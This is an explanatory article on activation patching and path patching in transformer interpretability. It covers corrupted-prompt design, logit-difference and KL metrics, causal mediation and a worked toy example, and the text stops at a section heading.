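# Path patching and activation patching with corrupted inputs

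## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one prompt, overwrites some of its internal values with values saved from a run on a second, slightly different prompt, and records how the output changes. Path patching is a narrower version in which the replacement reaches only chosen later parts of the network. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained models. Other names for activation patching or close variants of it include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

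Much of this work uses the same example sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task, called indirect object identification, is to predict whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause, in this case "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This result shows that the model can do the task, but it doesn't show which parts of the model are responsible.

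### The model as a graph of components

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most language models. Patching studies usually describe transformers in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at each token position. Every later component reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. A component can erase what an earlier one wrote only by adding the negative of it.

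Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, then converts these products into weights that sum to one. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, and a fourth matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream at the current position. So queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what information the head moves. At the final token of the example sentence, a few heads in GPT-2 small put more than half their weight on "Mary" and copy that name forward.

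The other kind of component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP layer, which makes 144 heads in all. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

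Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. It is therefore natural to draw the model as a graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and an edge means that one component reads another's output. A circuit is a part of this graph that researchers propose as responsible for a behaviour. They decide what to include in it mainly by patching.

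### Three runs

The procedure needs two prompts. The clean prompt is the original sentence. A suitable corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". It has the same length and grammar and differs in a single token. (The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment is able to find.) Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the standard sequence:

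1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the clean prompt and store the outputs of its components.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. **Patched run.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, discard its output and insert the stored output from the clean run. Everything downstream then recomputes from the altered residual stream.

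If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", the component carried information that matters for telling the two prompts apart. The experimenter repeats the third step for every component of interest. Patching every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per pair of prompts, or many more if each token position is patched separately. Zhang and Nanda averaged their results over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect.

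Patching a component that has the same output on both prompts changes nothing, however important the component is. For example, GPT-2 small presumably has components that register that the text is English and that a name should come next, but patching with the pair of prompts above cannot identify them.

Activation patching can also run in reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the version in the list denoising. Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the rest of the input is corrupted, while noising tests whether it is necessary, that is, whether the behaviour breaks without it.

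Noising and denoising can pick out different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising picks out the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, since damage to any of them breaks the completion. Denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still missing from the corrupted prompt, but restoring the neuron recovers the completion because its stored output was computed from clean versions of everything before it. A successful denoising patch can therefore depend on a long chain of earlier components that the experiment does not reveal.

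### Scoring the change

"Moves back towards Mary" needs a number. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The order of the two names in this formula stays the same in all three runs, even though "John" is the right answer to the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on clean sentences. Since logits are on a logarithmic scale, a difference of 3.56 on a given prompt means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

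Raw differences are hard to compare across prompts and models, so most studies rescale them:

score = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

A score of 0 means that the patched run is no better than the corrupted one, and 1 means full recovery. This formula remains in current use, for instance in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). Here is a worked case for a single head, with invented logits:

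| Run | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 12.0 | 14.5 | −2.5 |
| Patched (denoising) | 12.5 | 13.5 | −1.0 |

The score is (−1.0 + 2.5) / (3.5 + 2.5) = 1.5 / 6 = 0.25, so patching this one head closes a quarter of the gap. The model still ranks "John" higher, so a count of right answers would have shown no effect.

The same formula works for noising, but the score starts at 1 and a fall towards 0 indicates damage. If noising the same head lowered the clean logit difference from 3.5 to 3.0 (again, invented numbers), the score would be 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92. Scores can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. Zhang and Nanda got 1.04 when they restored a group of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as steering attention away from the repeated name. A negative score in a denoising run suggests that the component works against the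 right answer.

There are two reasons to measure logit difference rather than the probability of "Mary". First, logit difference is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, which have nothing to do with choosing between the names. Second, components add to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear function of it, so a component's contribution to the logit difference is roughly a fixed amount, while its contribution to the probability depends heavily on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses logits for the similar reason that they vary more smoothly from patch to patch.

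Probability also can't fall below zero, which limits how much a patch can lower it. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. As a result, the probability metric missed one of two heads known to make the right answer less likely, while logit difference detected both.

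Logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only breaks the model can raise the score. If a patch made the model give both names the same logit, the logit difference would be 0 and, using the numbers in the invented table, the score would be 2.5 / 6, or about 0.42. That is higher than the score of the head in the table, even though the patch restored none of the model's ability to do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the individual answers for this reason.

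A third measure compares the whole output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean run's probabilities P to another run's probabilities Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

with the sum running over every token t in the vocabulary. It equals zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The patching effect is the amount by which the patch reduces this divergence. KL divergence counts any departure from the clean run, whether it helps or harms the right answer, which is useful when some components work against the behaviour. The price is that it also picks up changes irrelevant to the task.

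### Total, direct and indirect effects

Activation patching is an application of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies causes that act through intermediate steps. According to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), James Robins and Sander Greenland formalised the split into direct and indirect effects in 1992, and Judea Pearl renamed the parts "natural" effects in 2001. Pearl's 2001 paper, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (online copy 2013), explains them with a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin, which is the mediator, also affects the disease.

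The total effect is the difference in outcome between giving the drug and withholding it. The natural direct effect is the difference made by giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at the level they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the difference made by giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with the drug, while withholding the drug itself. These two natural effects are nearly impossible to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but one can run the same neural network under both conditions.

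Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, describe their work as a first attempt to apply the method to language models. Others had already forced individual neurons on or off, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit the 2020 work with popularising the causal approach. Given "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this change is the total effect. To get the indirect effect through one neuron, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes under "man", which is a patched run. On a set of pronoun sentences, patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them.

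In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Transformers are not linear, and Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what follows for patching. In their account denoising measures the indirect effect alone, while noising measures the indirect effect plus an interaction term, which captures how far the component's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The full sum is

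total effect = indirect effect + direct effect + interaction

In the invented example, the total effect is 6. Denoising the head gained 1.5 and noising it lost 0.5, so the interaction is −1.0 and the direct effect, the part of the prompt's influence that bypasses the head, is 5.5. (Vaidvanathan and colleagues call Pearl's natural indirect effect the "pure" indirect effect and use "natural" for the noising version.) Vig and colleagues had found that their direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect without an interaction term. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the prompts, which differed by a single pronoun in that test. With less similar prompts, noising and denoising can rank the same heads quite differently.

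### What a single patch leaves open

So far, "indirect" has meant the prompt's influence through a component. Circuit research mostly uses the word differently, treating the component itself as the cause. A component's direct effect is the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through other components, and its indirect effect is the part that passes through them. From here on, the terms have these meanings.

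Patching a component measures its direct effect on the logits and its indirect effect through later components together. For example, noising one head lowered the logit difference by 0.5. That head may have written "Mary" directly into the final logits. It may instead have contributed nothing directly, but supplied the information that "John" is a repeat, which a later head used. Or its direct contribution may have been 2.0, and later heads made up 1.5 of that once it was noised. All three cases give the same result because everything downstream can respond to the patch and only the final logits are measured.

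Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that plain activation patching cannot distinguish. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B also reads A and strengthens or cancels its signal. Patching every component in turn does not show how they are connected either, because patching A or B would disturb the behaviour whether A feeds B or the two act independently. The order of the layers rules out some connections but cannot confirm that any of the others exist.

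There is a partial way around this for the last step. Since the logits are nearly linear in the residual stream, multiplying a component's output by the unembedding matrix gives its direct contribution to each logit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, compared this measure of direct effect with the total effect of knocking components out (ablation). The two agreed much less well than one might expect, because other heads grew in importance when some were removed. The unembedding method also applies only to the output, so it can't be used to tell whether one head acts on another directly or through a third. Testing that requires stopping the components in between from responding to the patch, which path patching does by freezing them.

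## How is a corrupted dataset built?

Patching can detect only what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that deal with the language of the prompt. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds components that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. A researcher therefore has to decide what the experiment should test before writing any corrupted prompts.

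*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) gives three requirements for a corrupted input. It should have the same length as the clean input and differ in only one or two tokens. It should have a different right answer. It should also belong to the same kind of task, so that both inputs activate the same circuit. "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of" make a good pair by these standards. "Paris is in" would be a poor prompt because it doesn't specify which fact the model should retrieve.

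The original and corrupted prompts should have the same number of tokens because a patch copies a component's output from one token position to the same position in another run. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" is the tenth token. If the first name in the corrupted version took two tokens, every later word would shift by one and the tenth token would be the comma. A patch at that position would then replace an output computed at a name with one computed at a comma. Wang and colleagues avoided this by drawing names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words, all one token long. They put these words into 15 sentence templates and used the same template for both prompts in a pair, so the prompts also share their grammar.

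### Four corruptions of one sentence

The example sentence can be corrupted in several ways, and each removes different information.

| Corruption | What the model receives | Removes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" changed to "Mary" | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Which name occurs twice | Both names, their order, and the fact that one occurs twice |
| Three unrelated names | "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" | All the original names and the repetition | The template, and the fact that names fill those three places |
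| Gaussian noise | The original sentence, with random numbers added to the embedding of the second "John" | Most of the information in that token, including that it is a name | All the other words |
| Averaging | The original sentence, with chosen components set to their mean output over a reference set | Whatever varies within the reference set | Whatever is constant within it |

Changing the second "John" to "Mary" leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so this pair of prompts can't identify a component that detects only that some name occurs twice. Using three unrelated names can identify it, but changes so much that a component with a large effect might be responding to the repetition, the name "Mary", or both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model and large ones for testing whether a proposed circuit is complete. They add that small changes make denoising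 more sensitive, which it usually needs to be, and noising less sensitive.

Even the one-token swap changes two things at once. In the clean sentence, the repeated name is "John", and it first appears as the second of the two opening names. After the swap, the repeated name is "Mary", and it first appears in the opening place. Wang and colleagues separated identity from position by building further versions of each sentence. They then took the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and patched their outputs from these versions into the original:

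| Source of the patch | Repeated name | Its first position | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (original) | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Reversed | Original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | Original | Reversed | −0.99 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

They also tried random names, which carry no information about the original name but preserve its position, and got 2.45. All the results roughly fit

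LD ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and identity is 0 for random names. These heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name first appeared. The one-token swap alone would have shown that they matter a great deal, but not why.

Which word is corrupted can also determine which heads researchers find. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they detected at most one of the three main heads that copy "Mary" to the output. They then left that word unchanged and replaced the two opening names with random ones. Using logit difference as the metric, they found all three name-copying heads but none of the heads that steer their attention. This is probably because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt, so restoring the steering signal can't help a later head copy it, while restoring a name-copying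 head's output reintroduces "Mary" directly.

### Averages over three-name sentences

Averaging works on components instead of on the prompt. The simplest way to switch a component off is to set its output to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components rely on its usual output as a constant. They replaced the output with its mean instead:

ā(p) = (1/N) · Σ a(xᵢ, p)

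Here a(xᵢ, p) is the component's output at token position p on sentence xᵢ, and the sum runs over N reference sentences. Taking the mean removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name a head has copied, but keeps information the sentences share, such as the fact that the head has copied some name.

Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name occurs twice. Sentences like the example all repeat a name, so averaging over them would leave the repetition signal in the mean output of any head that carries it. The head would then still contribute to the task after the researchers had supposedly switched it off.

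"Interpretability in the Wild" computes a separate mean activation for each sentence template. The third token is a name in sentences that begin "Then, Mary and John" but "and" in sentences that begin "After Mary and John". A mean over both templates would mix a component's response to a name with its response to a conjunction, so patching in that mean would damage the model's handling of grammar as well as names.

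They used the three-name dataset in two ways. For path patching, they paired each clean sentence with one three-name sentence from the same template. To switch off everything outside a proposed circuit, they used mean activations over the dataset. Unlike the activations from a single sentence, a mean may not match any activation the model produces on any input.

### The "01" dataset

The Mary and John task has one right answer and one obvious wrong one, but many tasks don't. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. Writing YY for the last two digits of the start year, they measured

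probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

The model averaged 81.7% over 10,000 such sentences.

Changing the last two digits of the start year to 01 corrupts a sentence whose end year must be later than its start year. If the start year is 1732, a component that normally raises the probability of every ending after 32 will, once patched, raise the probability of every ending after 01, including the wrong endings from 02 to 32. The strength of this corruption depends on the start year. With 1790, the corrupted input favours 89 wrong endings, but with 1703 it favours only two, so a patch can do much less harm.

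GPT-2's tokeniser limited which years Hanna and colleagues could use. It stores frequent strings as single tokens, including "1700" and years in the twentieth century. Ordinary text therefore never contains the token "17" followed by a separate "00", so the model isn't trained to predict "00" there, even where it would be arithmetically correct. The dataset leaves out all single-token years, along with the lowest and highest remaining year of each century, so that every sentence has at least one right and one wrong ending. The remaining start years run from the 1100s to the 1700s, with their last two digits between 02 and 98.

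Even then, the choice of 01 had a side effect. The heads that read the start year should attend to the same position whatever the year is, but they attend to it rather weakly when the year ends in 01. When Hanna and colleagues gave 01 inputs to these heads' queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, performance fell by 15% relative to their partial circuit. Patching with this dataset therefore changes both what the heads read and, to a lesser extent, where they attend.

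### Token replacement and Gaussian noise

Adding Gaussian noise to the token embeddings corrupts an input automatically, without the need to find matched words. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to study how GPT models recall facts. Zhang and Nanda tested it using noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. They ran several patching experiments with both noise and token replacement to compare the results.

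For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same sentence about the Kinkakuji Temple. They used GPT-2 XL, a larger model than GPT-2 small, and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the landmark's name. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported. When they replaced the landmark's tokens instead, the peak was hardly visible. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

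The amount by which noise exaggerates varies by task. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise, by a factor of up to four, but on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

The methods also detected different attention heads. In the name task, with probability as the measure, noise detected head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) but missed heads 8.10 and 9.9, while token replacement did the opposite. The results differed more in the year task, where token replacement found four heads that earlier circuit studies had also found, and noise found a scattered set with little overlap.

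Noise even gave one head's measured effect the wrong sign. On clean sentences, head 0.10 attends from the second "John" back to the first and signals the repetition, and Wang and colleagues found evidence that this helps the model. Under noise, restoring the head's clean output appeared to make the model worse. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.

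Noise also disrupted the heads that copy "Mary", although they sit much later in the model. On clean sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under token replacement, the two names swap roles, but the heads still select one name and copy it. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the heads that steer this attention brought full recovery under token replacement but scored only 0.49 under noise.

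Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that didn't occur in training, so that its components stop working normally. They call the evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are false. Head 0.10 is the most persuasive case, because there is separate evidence of what it does. For factual recall, nobody has an independent answer to check the peaks against. Zhang and Nanda advise replacing tokens wherever possible and considering noise only when there are no suitable words of matching length. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a practical weakness of noise, which is that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than in the original study.

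The choice of corruption also affects how much the probability metric misses. With the one-token swap, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the two heads known to suppress the right name, "Mary". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the average probability of "Mary" was 0.13, high enough for a drop to show, and they detected both heads. With three random names, the average was 0.0005, and they detected neither.

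A metric that divides by the corrupted probability has the opposite problem. In a 2023 study of arithmetic, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues scored patches partly by the relative change in the probability of the right answer. By that measure, a rise of 0.01 counts as a tenfold gain if the probability starts at 0.001, but only a 10% gain if it starts at 0.10. Zhang and Nanda found that this division produced extremely pronounced peaks under token replacement, where the starting probability is usually tiny.

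### Changing one number to another

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how such differences change what "important" means. The researchers gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with another number, often one somewhat larger than N or a round one. The aim was to find which heads use the value of N to make that prediction.

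They tested each of the 144 heads separately, first by adding Gaussian noise to the head's input and then by patching in the input from a prompt with a different number. For each, they measured the KL divergence from the original predictions and the probability that the model would continue with a number at all, which was 88.1% in the unedited model.

| Heads changed | Method | KL divergence | KL divergence among numbers only | Probability of a number |
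|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Noise | 0.025 | 0.006 | 82.5% |
| 5.6 | Another number | 0.011 | 0.008 | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | Noise | 0.017 | 0.004 | 83.9% |
| 6.1 | Another number | 0.003 | 0.002 | 88.3% |
| All | Noise | 2.328 | 0.883 | 26.9% |
| All | Another number | 3.108 | 3.393 | 88.1% |

Under noise, heads 5.6 and 6.1 both stand out, but they mostly affect whether the next token is a number and change very little among the numerical predictions. When the researchers patched in a different number, the probability of a numerical continuation hardly moved. They speculate that these two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Every corrupted prompt in the patching experiment also has a number there, so that information stays intact and the heads contribute little.

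Heads 5.6 and 6.1 seem to matter for predicting some number, but much less for predicting which one. Noise tests both effects at once, so a map of important heads based on it would include both kinds of head without distinguishing them. Noise can also have a weaker effect than patching. When applied to all the heads, it changed the choice among numbers much less (0.883 against 3.393), even though it reduced the probability of getting a number to 26.9%.

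### Cancelling unwanted heuristics

Matched prompts control for what they share, but a model may also use shortcuts that differ between them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example prompt "Which animal is bigger, [animal1] or [animal2]? The answer is:". A researcher using it to look for components that store facts about animals would also find components that favour the animal with the more common name.

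They suggest adding the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger". As a made-up example, suppose one component adds 0.4 to the logit of "dog" relative to "hippopotamus" because "dog" is the more common word. This lowers the logit difference by 0.4 for the "bigger" question and raises it by 0.4 for the "smaller" question, so the component's average contribution is zero. A component that uses the animals' sizes raises the difference for both questions, so its contribution does not cancel. Adding versions with the two animals swapped cancels a preference for the more recent word in the same way. Wang and colleagues also used templates in both name orders, which balances out any general preference for the first or second name.

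This only works if the researcher averages the effects before taking their absolute value, but then opposite effects can cancel out. If removing a component makes the model much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half, the average can be close to zero even though the component matters on every prompt. Looking at individual prompts, or at the average KL divergence, will reveal this.

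Ordinary web text has no template to balance, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used another randomly chosen passage as the corrupted input when they studied how a small model continues such text. This swap removes nearly everything specific to the original passage, so it can test whether a route through the model matters to its predictions, but not which property of the text the route carries.

### Paired datasets in 2025 and 2026

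Recent studies apply the same approach to newer models and longer prompts. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses five sets of prompt pairs on two GPT-2 models and two from the Qwen2.5 family. In the set that tests pronouns, the clean prompt is "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't", which should lead to "she", and the corrupted prompt replaces "So Emily" with "That person". The word "So" is filler that gives both prompts the same number of tokens. This corruption removes the evidence for "she" without supplying any for "he", unlike the swap from "John" to "Mary", which points to the opposite answer. The corrupted logit difference therefore depends on the model's default preference between the two pronouns.

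Another set uses Python docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. The clean prompt defines a function whose arguments include "page", "names" and "size", in that order. Its docstring describes "page" and "names", so the next argument to describe is "size". The corrupted version has "project", "target" and "new" in the function definition, but its docstring describes "image" and "update". This removes both the answer and the match between definition and docstring that would have led to it. Because several wrong answers are plausible, Andersen and colleagues take the correct answer's logit and subtract the highest logit among eight wrong argument names from both prompts.

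Tokenisation became a problem again with other models. GPT-2 handles the last two digits of a year as one token, but Qwen2.5 splits them into two, so Andersen and colleagues had to define the right and wrong answers digit by digit. Their version of the name task also shows why it helps to publish the code that generates a dataset. Their printed example changes only the second "John", to "Alex", but their command for generating the data replaces all three names, so "Mary" would remain available for copying only in the printed version.

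Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, extended paired prompts to reasoning that takes many steps. Their prompts contain facts and numbered rules written with letters, along with worked examples, and the model has to write out a chain of deductions. Three kinds of decision in this chain gave the models the most trouble: which premise to select, whether to stop selecting premises, and which rule to apply. Nguyen and colleagues wrote five corruption procedures that target these decisions:

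- changing a fact that the reasoning uses, which changes the premise to select;
- editing the conditions of two rules, which changes whether the model should add another premise;
- moving the content of a rule to a different rule number, which changes the number to write;
- changing the premise already selected, which changes the rule that applies;
- rewriting the worked examples so that they explore the facts in a different order.

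All five alterations preserve the format and length of the prompt. The researchers also feed the model the correct chain for each version instead of letting it write freely, so that the decision falls at the same token position in both runs. They can then patch at the altered text to find heads that read the information, and just before the decision to find heads that use it. Only about 3% of heads used the information, while the reading was spread more widely. Changing the order of exploration had weaker and less consistent effects.

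Data this tightly controlled is artificial, so a head found with it might matter only for reasoning about single letters. Nguyen and colleagues therefore disabled the heads they had found and tested the models on two existing logic benchmarks. Performance dropped sharply, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect.

### Checks before patching

Several problems with a corrupted dataset are cheap to detect before any patching begins:

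- **Compare the tokens.** Run both prompts through the tokeniser of the model under study and line them up position by position. Words that match in one model may not match in another.
- **Run both prompts unpatched.** The model should be able to do the task on the clean prompt. Zhang and Nanda discarded arithmetic problems that GPT-J got wrong. The two logit differences should also be well apart, since the usual score divides by the gap between them. If they were 3.5 and 3.1, a shift of only 0.1 would count as a 25% recovery.
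- **Look at the attention patterns.** If heads that normally concentrate on one word spread their attention in the corrupted run, the corruption has probably disturbed more than the intended information.
- **Try another replacement value.** A result that holds for "01" but not for other early years may reflect how the model treats "01".
- **Write down what the prompts share.** If the list contains something that the task depends on, such as the presence of a repeated name, a second dataset has to vary it.

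## How does path patching isolate one component's influence?

Activation patching replaces a component's output for every later part of the model, while path patching replaces it for only one chosen part. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find which attention heads in GPT-2 small directly affect the logits, and which earlier heads directly affect those heads. The sender is the component whose output they replace. The receiver is the later component, or the model's final output, that they allow the replacement to affect. They freeze all the other heads, holding them at their values from an unedited run on the clean prompt.

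### Four runs

Suppose the sender is one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and the receiver is one of the heads that copy "Mary". The experiment tests whether the sender acts on the receiver without going through any head in between:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the sender's output.
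3. **Frozen run.** Run the clean prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head frozen. At the receiver, save the value it would have computed from this altered input, then overwrite it with its clean value like the rest.
4. **Final run.** Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the value saved in step 3. Let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

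The freezing in step 3 ensures that the sender is the only head whose output differs from the clean run. Without it, any head between the sender and the receiver would read the altered residual stream, change its own output, and pass the change on to the receiver.

In step 4, the sender has its clean output again, so the corruption can affect the rest of the model only through the receiver. Heads after the receiver still respond to its changed output. Path patching therefore isolates only the sender's direct effect on the receiver, and the result also includes all of the receiver's direct and indirect effects on the logits.

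Wang and colleagues averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large average fall means the route from sender to receiver matters for the task. This method is a form of noising, and swapping the two prompts in each pair turns it into denoising.

The receiver can also be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. No heads come after this state, so step 4 only applies the last layer norm and the unembedding matrix. The result is the sender's direct effect on the output.

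### What counts as direct

Wang and colleagues freeze attention heads but let the MLP layers recompute. If the sender affects the receiver through an MLP layer, they count that effect as direct. Their definition of a direct effect excludes only routes through other heads, whereas the definition given earlier also excludes routes through MLP layers.

MLP layers contribute to the task. GPT-2 small could still choose the right name when any single MLP layer except the first was knocked out, but not when all the MLP layers after the first were knocked out together. A direct effect found by this method may therefore depend on several MLP layers that the experiment doesn't identify. To separate them, a researcher has to freeze them as well, or use them as senders and receivers.

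Path patching also recomputes the layer norms, which come before each attention layer and each MLP layer. A layer norm subtracts the mean from the residual stream and divides by a measure of its spread, so a change in one head's output rescales everything else the receiver reads. For example, if corrupting the sender reduced the spread by 10%, the unchanged parts of the residual stream would reach the receiver about 11% larger. Path patching includes this rescaling in the sender's effect, while the simpler way to measure a direct effect on the logits, multiplying the sender's output by the unembedding matrix, leaves it out.

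The experiment freezes the attention heads, which are the only components that move information between token positions. The sender's change therefore stays at the position where the sender wrote it until it reaches the receiver, which limits the routes a researcher needs to test.

### Queries, keys and values as receivers

An attention head's query, keys and values can each be a receiver. Changing the query or a key alters where the head attends, and changing a value alters what it copies.

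In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a name-copying head at the final token computes its query from that position, so only a sender that writes there can change the query directly. A sender that writes at the second "John" can directly change only the key or value that the head reads from that position. It can affect the query only if another head moves its information to the final token.

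When Wang and colleagues patch only a head's query, its keys and values stay the same as in the clean run, so any effect must come from a change in where the head attends. Patching the head's whole output would mix this change with changes in what the head copies.

They also use groups of heads as receivers. In step 3, each receiver's saved value comes from a run in which the other receivers are frozen, so the result excludes interactions within the group. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the same four runs for the larger GPT-2 Medium, with a small difference. In its version, every head downstream of the sender is frozen except the receivers, which recompute along with the MLP layers, so a receiver in a later layer could respond to one in an earlier layer. The two descriptions are equivalent when there is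 only one receiver or all receivers are in the same layer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input, x, two components, A and B, and an output y:

A = 2x

B = 3A + x

y = A + B + x

The clean input is x = 1, which gives A = 2, B = 7 and y = 10. The corrupted input is x = 0, which makes A, B and y all 0. A affects y both directly and through B.

| Experiment | A as read by B | A as read by y | B | y | Fall in y |
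|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 | – |
| Activation patching of A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Path patching, A to y | 2 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Path patching, A to B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Activation patching sets A to 0 for both B and y. B falls to 1, since it still gets x = 1 directly, and y falls by 8. To isolate the direct path, path patching freezes B at 7 and gives y the corrupted A, so y falls by 2. For the path through B, the frozen run computes B from the corrupted A and saves the result, 3 × 0 + 1 = 1. The final run restores A to 2 and sets B to 1, so y = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, a fall of 6.

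The two path effects add up to the total of 8 because every step in this network is linear.

Patching B itself with its corrupted value of 0 lowers y by 7. Of this drop, 6 comes from A and 1 comes from the input that B reads directly. Activation patching of B therefore can't show how much of B's effect on y comes from A.

### A separate input for every path

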